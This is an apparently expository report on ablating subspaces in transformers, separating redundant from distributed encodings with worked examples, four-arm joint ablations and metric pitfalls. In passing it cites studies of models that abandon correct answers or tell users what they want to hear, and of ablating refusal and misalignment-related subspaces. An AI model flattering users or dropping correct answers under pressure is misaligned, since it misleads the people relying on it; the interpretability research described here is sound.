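# Single and joint subspace ablation in transformers: telling redundant from distributed encoding

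## What do "redundant" and "distributed" mean inside a transformer?

Subspace ablation is an experimental method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. A researcher deletes part of the network's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) during a run and measures how much worse the network does at some task. Here the network is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. A single ablation deletes one part of the activations, and a joint ablation deletes two or more in the same run.

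Researchers need both because a single ablation is ambiguous. If deleting a part changes nothing, the part may be irrelevant to the task, it may matter but share its information with a second part, or the information may be spread so thinly over many parts that no single one matters much. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example in a transformer whose design makes certain units compute an approximate "A and B". Deleting any one of these units has essentially no effect on the model's prediction error. Deleting all of them raises the error by 0.65 nats, which means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about half on (geometric) average. Many copies of one computation would produce this result, and so would one computation spread over many units. The paper notes that single deletions cannot distinguish between the two.

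### The residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, the vector has 768 numbers. This is the residual stream. Attention layers, each made of several "heads", copy information from one position to another; MLP layers process each position on its own. Every layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds its result back in. After n such writes the vector is

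h = e + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

where e is the initial vector for the token (and, in some models, its position) and each w is one component's write. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, stresses that this sum is exact, so whatever a layer finds in the stream decomposes into contributions from identifiable writers. The simplification lies on the reading side. Most layers rescale the vector before they read it, and reviews such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) leave this normalisation out to keep the additive picture simple.

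A layer reads the vector linearly, by taking weighted sums of its coordinates, so it responds to some directions and not to others. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) draws two consequences that matter for ablation. First, a single head works with a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. Second, a write persists until some later layer adds its negative. The same fact can therefore be in the stream twice, or it can exist only as the sum of several layers' writes.

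Usually, no single one of the 768 numbers holds a given fact. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the subject is plural". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that a feature may lie along any direction, because one could apply an invertible linear map to all the vectors, undo it in the weights that read them, and get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates in trained models do have some special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that normalises each coordinate separately.

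Networks can also hold more features than they have dimensions by giving them nearly orthogonal directions, which causes some interference between features. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrates this in small artificial networks. Where this happens in a real model, deleting one direction also removes a small part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

### Subspaces, complements and projections

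One direction is sometimes not enough to describe what a transformer encodes. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, and *Talking Heads* describes a three-dimensional region of GPT-2's activations that forms part of a channel between earlier and later layers. A subspace consists of every weighted sum of a chosen set of directions. In three-dimensional space, for example, lines and planes through the origin are subspaces. The complement of a subspace consists of all the directions at right angles to it. Orthogonal projection onto a subspace gives the part of a vector that lies in the subspace, and the remainder lies in the complement.

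If h = (2, 1, 3) and the subspace is the horizontal plane, spanned by the x and y axes, then the projection of h onto the plane is (2, 1, 0) and its projection onto the complement is (0, 0, 3). The two projections add up to h, so deleting the plane's component leaves (0, 0, 3).

The subspace can also be a line that doesn't follow an axis, such as the line along u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), a direction of length one. The amount of h along u is the dot product, 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2, so the projection is 2u = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and the remainder is (0.8, −0.6, 3). The remainder has no component along u, though all its coordinates are nonzero. For a subspace of k dimensions, the projection is UUᵀh, where the columns of U are k directions of length one at right angles to each other. Researchers sometimes take the complement within a stated larger space. Within the horizontal plane, for example, the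 complement of u is the line along (−0.8, 0.6, 0).

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, treat a subspace as something like a variable in a program. In their three-dimensional example, the horizontal xy plane holds one of three mutually exclusive features (if the subject is Alice, it cannot be Bob), and the vertical z axis holds one of two others. If we split the same space into the xz plane and the y axis instead, the plane mixes the two variables. Even a very small subspace can be important to what a model does. Wang deletes a two-dimensional subspace in six models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which destroys 82 to 96 per cent of their induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed last time.

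Ablation replaces an activation, or its component in one subspace, with a value that doesn't depend on the input, usually zero or an average over many inputs. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activation. The drop is the resulting decrease in a specified measure of behaviour.

Activation patching instead replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. In an example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), a researcher runs the model on "The manager", patches in an activation from a run on "The managers", and checks how far the model's preference moves from "is" towards "are".

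### One name, stored in different ways

Suppose a model reads "Anna and Ben had lunch. The second of them paid. The person who paid was" and must output a name. The prompts vary in the order of the two names and in whether the first or second person paid.

Suppose the residual stream contains two orthogonal one-dimensional subspaces, A and B, with components a and b. Each component is +1 or −1, and ablation sets it to 0. Later layers compute a score s from a and b. The model predicts "Anna" if s is positive and "Ben" if s is negative. Its confidence increases as s moves away from zero, and at zero it favors neither name.

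In a **redundant** encoding, earlier layers have already computed who paid and written the full answer twice. Both components are +1 for Anna and −1 for Ben, and later layers compute s = sign(a + b). Deleting either A or B leaves the score unchanged, because the remaining component fixes the sign. The behaviour fails only when both are deleted. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. The bottle still breaks if either rock is taken away, so a test that removes one rock at a time would wrongly suggest that neither rock matters. Saturation could have the same effect in a network. Two neurons might each push a third almost to its maximum, so that the second adds hardly anything.

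In an **additive distributed** encoding, each subspace holds half the evidence, so s = a/2 + b/2. Deleting A halves the score, but the model still outputs the right name, only with less confidence. A researcher who measured only accuracy would see no drop and could mistake this for the redundant case. "Redundant" therefore always means redundant with respect to some stated measure.

A **conjunctive distributed** encoding splits information across two components that must be combined to recover it. Component a records whether the payer was the first person named (+1) or the second (−1), and component b records whether Anna was named first (+1) or second (−1). Later layers multiply them, s = a × b. If the second person paid and Anna was named second, the product is +1 and the model outputs "Anna". Deleting either component makes the product zero. Neither subspace holds the name on its own,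 so if all four combinations are equally common, someone who knew a exactly but not b would still have even odds on who paid.

Mueller expected additive effects to be the general rule, with every component having its own measurable effect, and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown true simultaneous redundancy in a large language model. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* has since reported something close to it, though in a purpose-built model. A further test on that model found that the first layer computes a handful of operations with about 180 units for each, while layers 9 and 10 use a distributed code that no single unit reproduces. One network can apparently use both kinds of encoding at different depths, and deleting single units does not distinguish them.

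These terms have no settled definitions. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) applies "redundant encoding" to models such as Pythia and GPT-2 in which a concept's direction persists through the later layers, so the choice of layer at which to suppress it hardly matters. That may well be a single copy carried forward through the network. If there were two copies side by side, suppressing only one would have no effect.

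### Present, used and needed

Papers on ablation often conflate three claims that need different evidence. Information is present in a subspace if someone can recover it from the activations' component there, typically by training a linear probe (a simple classifier) on that component. The model uses the information if later layers read it and the output depends on it. The model needs the subspace if the behaviour fails without it.

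*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests, as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening at that layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that this is *the* refusal mechanism, since others may exist elsewhere.

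Measurements show a gap between the information present in a model's activations and the information the model uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the activations into thousands of features. They then deleted small sets of features and counted how many of the model's True/False answers flipped. Deleting sixteen features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13 per cent of the answers. Deleting sixteen that ranked high for the probe alone flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random features flipped 1 per cent. Yet deleting the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as deleting the shared ones. This is one probe on one model, and on held-out data the contrast between shared and probe-only features shrank to 12.2 against 8.5 per cent.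 Features that rank high for the probe therefore have some effect on the answer, but they are a poor guide to what drives it. That is a weaker claim than the paper's title, but it still supports treating presence and use as different things.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) uses a two-coordinate example to distinguish what is used from what is needed. If a quantity y is written into the stream twice, as h = (y, y), and the first coordinate is deleted, a fresh probe can still read y perfectly from the second. The model's behaviour collapses if later layers read the first coordinate, but doesn't change if they read the second. Jiang found the first pattern in small models that track how deeply brackets nest. Deleting the probe's direction removed close to a third of task accuracy, while a refitted probe recovered the nesting depth as well as before. Two copies therefore make an encoding redundant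 only if later layers can run on either one.

In the lunch example, the redundant encoding has the payer's name in both A and B. The model uses both, but it can do without either one as long as it has the other, and no test of A alone can reveal this. In the conjunctive encoding, the model requires both A and B, even though a probe for the payer's name would find nothing in either one alone.

A researcher who deletes one copy and sees no drop in performance may wrongly rule out that subspace. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a 2016 experiment on mice, which studied a cortical area that is active in both hemispheres while the animal prepares a movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, the preparatory activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the delay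 ended. Either hemisphere could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side could not have shown.

Mueller also concludes that testing components one at a time could skew the field's overall picture of transformers. Some kinds of behaviour may be more prone to redundant storage than others. If so, the components that such tests miss are not a random sample, and published accounts of how models work will be least complete for those behaviours.

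## How is a subspace removed alone, kept alone, or removed with another?

Removing a subspace starts from the projection UUᵀh introduced above. Several statistical methods supply the directions in U, and the choice between them matters a good deal, but the arithmetic is the same for all of them. Write P for the projector UUᵀ. Single ablation subtracts the projected part from the activation h:

h → (I − P)h

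Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The researcher applies the formula with a hook, a short function that intercepts the activation at a chosen layer and passes on the modified version. The model's weights do not change.

The intact and ablated runs should differ only in whether the ablation hooks are installed. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), a study of chat models that abandon a correct answer, does this by generating both sets of outputs with the same code. The ablation also changed some of the models' first answers, before any capitulation could occur, so the comparison includes only questions that the model first answered correctly in both runs.

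Subtracting the whole component sets it to zero, which may be a value the model almost never meets. Suppose h = (2, 1, 3), the subspace is the x axis, and the x coordinate averages 5 over many inputs. Plain ablation gives (0, 1, 3), and later layers now receive an x coordinate far below its usual range. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, avoid this by removing only the variation around the mean activation μ:

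h → h − P(h − μ)

If the mean on the x axis is 5, replacing x with the mean gives (5, 1, 3). The model loses the information x carried about this particular input but keeps the typical value. Replacement values other than zero and the mean are also possible, and the size of the drop depends on the choice. Researchers can also remove only a fraction of the component. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, write the operation as h → (I − αP)h, where α = 1 is full removal.

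### Keeping only the subspace

The keep-only test swaps P and I − P, so the activation becomes Ph, or μ + P(h − μ) in the mean-preserving form. The researcher then measures how much of the behaviour is left.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports both tests on Pythia-1B, an open language model, using a task in which it had to close nested brackets. The researchers fitted subspaces for four things the task requires: the current token, the stack of brackets still open, the position in the text, and the answer. They then replaced the output o of each of 24 components (10 MLPs and 14 attention heads) with UUᵀo, and replaced the outputs of the eight first-layer heads with their averages at each position. The model kept 76.3 per cent of its preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one.

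A control in the same experiment complicates this apparently strong support for the four named variables. Ji and colleagues kept the directions along which each component's output varied most (128 per MLP, 64 per head), chosen without reference to brackets, and 90.3 per cent of the preference survived. The named space is roughly similar in size, with between 70 and 190 directions. A high keep-only score therefore shows that a subspace is large enough and in the right region, but not that the labels on its directions are correct.

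Low scores are also ambiguous. Keeping only one small subspace of the whole residual stream deletes the current token's identity, its position and everything else that later layers use. The behaviour may fail because the subspace lacks the relevant information, or because the layers that read it have lost something else they need. Restricting the test to one component's output removes less, since the rest of the stream stays intact.

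A keep-only test can also vary the number of directions it keeps. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* deletes everything that one layer's "A and B" units add to the stream, then adds back an approximation of rank r (confined to r directions) and increases r until the model's prediction error recovers. Restoring 95 per cent of the loss takes four directions in the first layer and about 256 in layers 9 and 10. The contrast between early and late layers described above comes from this test.

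### The four arms

To test two subspaces A and B together, a researcher runs the model four times on the same inputs: intact, with A removed, with B removed, and with both removed in the same run. The layer, the positions and the replacement value have to be the same throughout. Subtracting each ablated score from the intact one gives three drops, D(A), D(B) and D(A,B), and from these the interaction:

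D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B)

If the two removals do separate damage, the joint drop equals the sum of the single drops and the interaction is zero.

*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to all 15 pairs among six attention heads in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions. For one pair in the first layer, the drops in the model's decision score from removing each head alone add up to 2.244, but removing both lowers the score by only 0.732, an interaction of −1.512. Adding the single drops therefore overestimates the joint drop by a factor of about three. At least one of the two heads must lower the score by 1.122 or more when removed alone, so removing both does less harm than removing that one.

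### Why the complement is the wrong partner

If B is the complement of A, the parts of h in A and B add up to h, so removing both deletes the entire activation at that site, whatever A is.

Suppose that deleting the whole activation at some layer lowers accuracy by 60 points. Removing a subspace A that matters lowers it by 40 points, and removing A's complement lowers it by 50. For a small random subspace, the corresponding drops are 0 and 60. The joint drop is 60 in both cases, because removing a subspace and its complement deletes the whole activation. The interactions differ (−30 for A and 0 for the random subspace) only because the single drops differ. The fourth arm, joint removal, therefore adds only a constant that a researcher could measure once, before choosing A.

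If the hook zeroes the whole residual stream at every position, later layers have no access to the prompt, and the score falls to the constant value the model would get without the question. This joint ablation therefore cannot show how two parts of the stream combine.

Joint removal is informative when the second component removed is bounded. A second learned subspace is the cleanest choice, because the drop in performance can then be attributed to that particular pair. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) does something close to this in a network trained on three tasks. It finds a subspace for each task, removes two of them at once, and finds the third task largely unaffected. This tests whether the subspaces are specific to their tasks. A test for redundancy would instead measure a single behaviour that both removed subspaces might support.

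Another option is to fix a larger space first, such as the 50 directions along which activations vary most, and split only that space into A and its partner. If Q projects onto the larger space, the partner's projector is Q − P. The joint drop is still the same for every A inside the larger space, so part of the problem remains. But ablation leaves the directions outside that space intact, and if the model still performs the task at a reduced level, the joint drop can be larger or smaller than the sum of the single drops.

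The larger space can also be the output of one component. Ji and colleagues nudged one component's weights, recorded how its output changed, and added to a clean run either the whole change, its projection onto the named subspace, or the remainder. This adds a change to the run, whereas ablation deletes something, but the effects of the parts can be compared with the effect of the whole in the same way. For one MLP, the two parts separately produced 22.7 and 77.5 per cent of the whole change's effect on the model's predictions, so their effects were almost exactly additive. For a late attention head, they produced 66.2 and 45.4 per cent, so their effects overlapped even though the parts were orthogonal vectors.

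What remains after the named subspaces are removed may also be useful. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, a 2026 paper on vision models, removing the motion or colour subspace hurts the matching task much more than the other. Removing the remainder hurts both tasks about equally, so it must hold or support information that both need. It may also hold further copies of what the two subspaces contain.

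A few architectures already divide the residual stream. Hyper-connections, for example, replace it with several parallel streams that the network mixes at each layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) zeroes two of these streams at one layer while holding the mixing weights at their clean values, so that the deletion cannot alter the routing. It then restores one stream from a stored clean run and measures how much of the damage disappears. If the restoration happens at the same layer as the deletion, the network ends up in the same state as if only the other stream had been deleted, which is a single ablation that the four arms already include.

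### Merging subspaces that overlap

A second mistake is easy to make in the joint arm when working hooks for A and B already exist. Installing both hooks at the same layer applies one projection after the other, which is correct if A and B are orthogonal but wrong if they are merely different.

Suppose the two directions are a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is h = (1, 1). Removing a leaves (0, 1). The dot product of this with b is 0.8, so removing b subtracts 0.8b = (0.48, 0.64) and leaves (−0.48, 0.36). The first coordinate is no longer zero, so removing b has put back some of a. Removing b first and then a gives (0, −0.12), so the result depends on which hook runs first. Subtracting both projections from the original h at once gives (−0.84, −0.12), which removes neither direction, because the part that a and b share is subtracted twice.

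In this example a and b together span the whole plane, so a correct joint ablation leaves (0, 0). The sequential version instead turns any starting vector (x, y) into y × (−0.48, 0.36). A later layer can still recover y exactly from this result, though at 60 per cent of its original size. That 0.6 is the cosine of the angle between a and b, so more survives when the two directions are closer.

*Comparing the Methods of Alternating and Simultaneous Projections for Two Subspaces* (2023), a mathematics paper, proves a general result which implies that removing A and then B eliminates only A and the directions in B that are orthogonal to A. If A and B are distinct lines that aren't orthogonal, this removes one dimension instead of the intended two.

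The remedy is to merge the subspaces before projecting. Put all the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W and use

P = W(WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ

The middle factor corrects for the overlap. *OrthoEraser* (2026), which presents a method for erasing concepts from models, shows that the whole product equals QQᵀ, where Q comes from a QR decomposition, which turns independent columns into orthonormal ones. For a and b, the decomposition keeps a, subtracts b's component along a, and rescales the rest to (0, 1). The inverse doesn't exist if one direction is a linear combination of the others, so Ji and colleagues merge their subspaces with a singular value decomposition that discards redundant directions. Their token, stack and answer spaces have 11, 24 and 3 dimensions, and the merged space has all 38, so no directions were redundant.

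Projecting out directions in sequence does work when each new direction is learned from data that have already lost the earlier ones. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a widely used procedure that trains a classifier for some attribute, projects out its direction, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats. Each new direction is then orthogonal to the earlier ones, so the combined projections remove all of them. The method still computes the final projector from an explicit formula, in case the directions are not orthogonal in practice. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) warns that multiplying the raw projectors is a different algorithm, which can return to a direction it has already removed.

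Subspaces commonly overlap in language models. Sharma and colleagues extracted two-dimensional subspaces for different categories of refusal, such as refusing copyright violations or deceptive requests, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They scored overlap from 0 (orthogonal) to 1 (identical) by averaging the squared cosines of the angles between two subspaces. The raw subspaces overlapped heavily, largely because they all included directions tied to the decision to refuse or comply. Removing one category's subspace often shifted the model's decisions on other categories about as much as on that category.

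Merging fixes the joint arm, but the single arms still share some damage. Cho and colleagues showed this in twelve vision networks by rotating the subspaces for number and proportion towards or away from each other by up to 15 degrees. As the angle narrowed, removing one subspace did more harm to a linear decoder for the other quantity. D(A) and D(B) then both include the loss of the common part, while D(A,B) counts it once, which pushes the interaction below zero even without redundancy. One way to address this is to pair A with only the part of B that is orthogonal to A, then repeat the experiment with the roles reversed. If the two versions disagree, the common part accounts for much of the effect.

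### Which layer, and which position?

A hook at one layer removes what earlier layers have written into the subspace, but later layers can still write to it. They can restore the deleted component if the information also exists elsewhere in the residual stream, or at another token position that an attention head can read from. In the lunch example, deleting the payer's name at the last word has little effect if a head two layers later copies it again from an earlier word.

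For this reason Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, took a single direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer Llama model and projected it out at all 80 layers. The direction tracked whether the model answered a mildly awkward request or asked a clarifying question. Removing it cut the clarifying questions from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when he swapped the fitting and test prompts. Removing a random direction made almost no difference. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale* goes further and projects its direction out at the input, middle and output of every layer, so that nothing remains along it wherever a layer might read it.

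Ji and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how much we can miss by removing a subspace from only one component. Removing the open-bracket subspace from the output of a single MLP changed accuracy by −2.5 percentage points in layer 1, +0.4 in layer 2 and −18.7 in layer 3. Removing it from five MLPs and three heads together lowered accuracy by 46.6 points. The layer 2 removal also reduced the model's preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one by 18 per cent, so it did some damage that accuracy did not reflect.

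Removing a direction at every layer can show that the behaviour depends on it, but not at which layers. A fixed direction also may not mean the same thing at layer 5 as at layer 60. Ji and colleagues allowed for this by merging the subspaces fitted at several neighbouring layers. Jiang instead tested one layer at a time, removing the direction fitted to that layer's own activations. The hook has to act at the exact point in the model where the direction was fitted, because a direction fitted to a layer's output has no guaranteed meaning halfway through the layer.

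*The Concept Allocation Zone* predicted that ablation would work best in the middle of the layers where a concept forms, but the prediction failed. The choice of layer mattered more in Qwen and Gemma than in the models whose encoding the paper calls redundant. The latter models are also older and handle token positions differently, so the difference may be unrelated to how the models store concepts.

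*From Edges to Depth* (2026) checks for rewriting directly in a vision transformer. It replaces the value of the one direction out of 768 that encodes depth, or how far away things are, with the value from another image, and leaves the other 767 dimensions unchanged. It then applies a depth probe to each later layer. If the swapped value persists at nearly full strength, the residual stream is just carrying it forward. If it fades, later layers are recomputing depth from the rest of the activation, and ablating the direction at one layer will understate how much the model relies on it.

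### Deleting a write or projecting the stream

Many experiments, including the jet study, remove a component instead of a direction. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies the output of each head or MLP by a gate of 1 or 0 before adding it to the residual stream. Setting the gate to 0 removes the component's direct contribution to the model's output and its effects through later layers.

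Khemais (2026) points out in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* that removing a component is not the same as projecting out the directions it writes along. The projection also removes those directions from every other component's write. The two operations agree in general only if the remaining components' writes are orthogonal to the removed directions.

Suppose two heads write w₁ = (3, 1) and w₂ = (1, 2), so the stream holds their sum, (4, 3). The subspace of interest is the x axis.

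| Operation | What remains in the stream |
|---|---|
| Delete head 1's write | (1, 2) |
| Remove the x axis from head 1's write only | (1, 3) |
| Remove the x axis from the whole stream | (0, 3) |

The middle row is the operation that Ji and colleagues used, (I − UUᵀ)o. A researcher can also build it permanently into the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) edits six matrices, the two that write to the stream in each of layers 18, 24 and 30, so that they can no longer write into a chosen subspace. The paper acknowledges that every other layer still can. The stream is the sum of the initial token vectors and everything the layers write, so the edit would match a projection at every layer only if it covered all of these. The paper also corrects an earlier description of one of the edits, which had placed it in the matrices that read from the stream,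 when the code changed those that write to it.

Deleting writes is practical because two deletions never need merging. Each sets its own term of the sum to zero, and the order makes no difference. But it also changes what counts as a single ablation. If two heads each write the full answer along the same direction, deleting only one leaves the answer in place, and a researcher would call the heads redundant. Projecting out the direction removes both copies together and the behaviour fails, so the same model appears to depend on a single subspace with no backup.

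## What do the patterns of drops mean?

The four arms give two single drops, a joint drop and the interaction D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B). The usual words for an interaction ("redundancy", "synergy", "coupling") already imply a cause, so this section uses the three more neutral labels below. They are working labels, not terms from the literature.

A negative interaction is a *shared load*, where the two ablations partly destroy the same thing, so adding the single drops counts some damage twice. An interaction near zero is a *complementary load*, where each ablation destroys something different. A positive interaction is a *hidden load*, where the joint ablation causes damage that the single ablations don't.

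The lunch example produces one of each pattern. Its drops are in the score for the correct name, which is 1 in the intact model.

| Encoding | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Interaction | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant, s = sign(a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | hidden load |
| Additive, s = a/2 + b/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | complementary load |
| Conjunctive, s = a × b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | shared load |

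Rearranging the formula shows where the sign comes from:

interaction = [D(A,B) − D(B)] − D(A)

The bracketed term is the drop from removing A after B has been removed, and D(A) is the drop from removing A while B is still there. If A can stand in for B, removing A causes a larger drop once B is gone, so the interaction is positive. If A is useful only together with B, removing A causes no further drop once B is gone, so the interaction is negative.

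A researcher can't read the table from right to left to infer the encoding from the label alone. Each label has several possible causes, and the choice of measure can change the label even when the model stays the same.

### Redundancy with a plus sign and with a minus sign

Published papers disagree even about which sign of the interaction indicates redundancy. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* calls the first-layer heads L0H1 and L0H2 the most strongly redundant of its fifteen pairs because their joint drop falls so far short of the sum of their single drops (an interaction of −1.512). *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) uses the same convention for medical language models. It ablates attention heads and a set of MLP neurons separately and together, and interprets an interaction of −1.806 in one model, AlphaMed-8B, as pronounced redundancy. *Exhaustive Circuit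 Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) also uses this convention, and reports that the joint effect of two features averages 74 per cent of the sum of their single effects.

Studies of backup components instead infer redundancy when the joint drop is larger than the sum of the single drops. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes eleven heads from GPT-2 small on a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. The single drops add up to 0.67 and the joint drop is 1.30, so the paper infers that some of the heads take over when others are removed.

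This report calls parts redundant when each can support the behaviour alone, and under that definition the backup studies have the right sign for redundancy. The jet-tagger study explains its negative interaction by saying that when one head is off, the other partly compensates. But compensation makes the single drops small and stops when both heads are off, so it should push the joint drop above the sum of the single drops. The negative convention makes some sense because when two removals overlap, the second is partly superfluous, but this is redundancy between the removals rather than between the parts.

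A negative interaction can come from a conjunctive code or from a chain. If A passes a signal to B and B passes it on, ablating either one stops the signal, and ablating both has no further effect. A chain may well explain the milder results in the jet study. L0H1 has interactions of −0.31 to −0.44 with the four circuit heads in later layers, and other experiments in the paper trace a signal from L0H1 into exactly those heads.

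The headline pair needs more caution. The paper's fifteen sums determine the single drop of every head, and for the four pairs whose heads sit in the same layer they give this:

| Pair | Single drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| L0H1 and L0H2 | 1.51 and 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H3 and L1H0 | 1.50 and 0.74 | 0.74 |
| L1H3 and L1H1 | 1.50 and 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0 and L1H1 | 0.74 and 0.64 | 0.64 |

For all four same-layer pairs, the joint drop equals the smaller single drop, to within rounding. Interchangeable copies can't produce this pattern, because removing both should hurt at least as much as removing either one. We would expect it if the code that switched off the second head in a layer accidentally switched the first one back on. The published numbers can't confirm that explanation, but a real interaction would have to match one head's single drop in all four pairs. Such an error wouldn't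 affect the pairs that span two layers, and their interactions are between −0.44 and +0.02. Until someone reruns the same-layer pairs, the −1.512 is poor evidence for redundancy under either convention.

### Other routes to the same sign

Positive interactions don't require copies either. Suppose one group of heads, the writers, adds 4 to the margin in favour of the correct name, and a second group, the suppressors, subtracts half of what the writers add. The intact margin is 2. Removing the writers leaves 0, a drop of 2. Removing the suppressors leaves 4, a drop of −2. Removing both leaves 0, a drop of 2. The interaction is therefore 2 − 2 + 2 = +2, a hidden load even though no head has a copy. If the suppressors subtracted a fixed amount instead, the interaction would be zero.

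Opposition of this kind can matter more than backup. On the name-completion task, *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measures a departure from additivity of 1.830 logits between the main name-writing heads and the heads that oppose them, which is larger than the departure between the main heads and their backups. (A logit is the model's raw score for a token, before scores are converted to probabilities.) The contrast between the two interactions also depends on the replacement value, at 0.750 with mean ablation and 0.413 with zero ablation.

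Compensation from outside the tested pair can lower the interaction. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), secondary neurons contribute more to the model's verdict when two main neurons are ablated together than when either is ablated alone. If the compensation in the joint ablation exceeds the total across the two single ablations, it shrinks the joint drop and makes the interaction more negative, whereas compensation within the pair raises the interaction.

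Several of these mechanisms may operate at once, in which case a single number per pair records only their net effect. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore gives each pair of heads in GPT-2 separate scores for synergy and redundancy. Pairs within one family of heads average 0.200 for synergy and 0.039 for redundancy, so a net score of 0.161 would hide the redundancy. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) looked for a rule to predict the sign of the interaction in its examples and found none.

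Dividing the interaction by the expected drop, to get a percentage, can also make a small interaction look large when the expected drop is small. The largest ratio in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* is +0.678, for the model AFM-OpenMed, but it comes from an interaction of 0.122 over an expected drop of 0.180. AlphaMed-8B's far larger interaction gives a ratio of only −0.237. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* rightly bases its one claim on the raw interaction and does not interpret the smaller ones without replication.

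### Accuracy gives two codes the same pattern

Suppose two codes differ in exactly the way the experiment is meant to detect. Let a be 1 when subspace A is intact and 0 when it is ablated, and define b the same way for subspace B. The margin is the correct token's logit minus the wrong token's logit, so the model answers correctly when the margin is positive.

In the additive code, each subspace contributes 2, and the rest of the network leans towards the wrong answer by 1:

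margin = 2a + 2b − 1

The margin is 3 in the intact model, 1 after either single ablation, and −1 after the joint ablation. In the redundant code, either subspace supplies the full 3 and a second copy adds nothing:

margin = 3·max(a, b) − 1

This margin is 2 in the intact model, still 2 after either single ablation, and −1 after the joint ablation.

Both models answer correctly in the first three arms and wrongly in the fourth, so the accuracy drops are 0, 0 and 100 points for both. The margin drops are 2, 2 and 4 for the additive code and 0, 0 and 3 for the redundant code. The additive code has no interaction in the margin, but it shows the largest possible hidden load in accuracy.

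A hidden load in accuracy therefore shows that either part alone is enough to get the answer right, but not whether the encoding is redundant or distributed. Each part may hold a full copy (redundant), or each may hold half of a total that was twice as large as it needed to be (distributed).

The result also depends on which prompts the researcher picks. Suppose the code is still additive and only the strength of the rest of the network's lean towards the wrong answer changes. If the lean is 3 instead of 1, the intact margin is 1, and either single ablation lowers it to −1. The accuracy drops are then 100, 100 and 100, an interaction of −100 points. If half the prompts have a lean of 1 and half a lean of 3, the drops are 50, 50 and 100, and the interaction is zero. The same additive code can therefore get all three labels, even though its interaction in the margin is always zero.

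This matters in practice because researchers commonly test only prompts that the intact model answers correctly. There are good reasons to do so, but if the model answers most of those prompts by a wide margin, accuracy is more likely to hide a subspace's contribution. Prompts that the model only just gets right have the opposite effect.

### KL divergence bends the scale too

Many studies score damage with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's probabilities have moved from the intact model's. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), ranks attention heads this way. Although KL has no threshold, it doesn't avoid the problem with accuracy, because it isn't proportional to the change in the logits.

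Let pᵢ be the intact probability of token i, and suppose an ablation changes that token's logit by δᵢ. The new probability is pᵢ exp(δᵢ), divided by the sum of such terms over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL gives

KL = log Σ pᵢ exp(δᵢ) − Σ pᵢ δᵢ

For small changes, the logarithm is approximately the mean of δ plus half its variance, both weighted by p. The second term subtracts the mean, which leaves

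KL ≈ ½ Var(δ)

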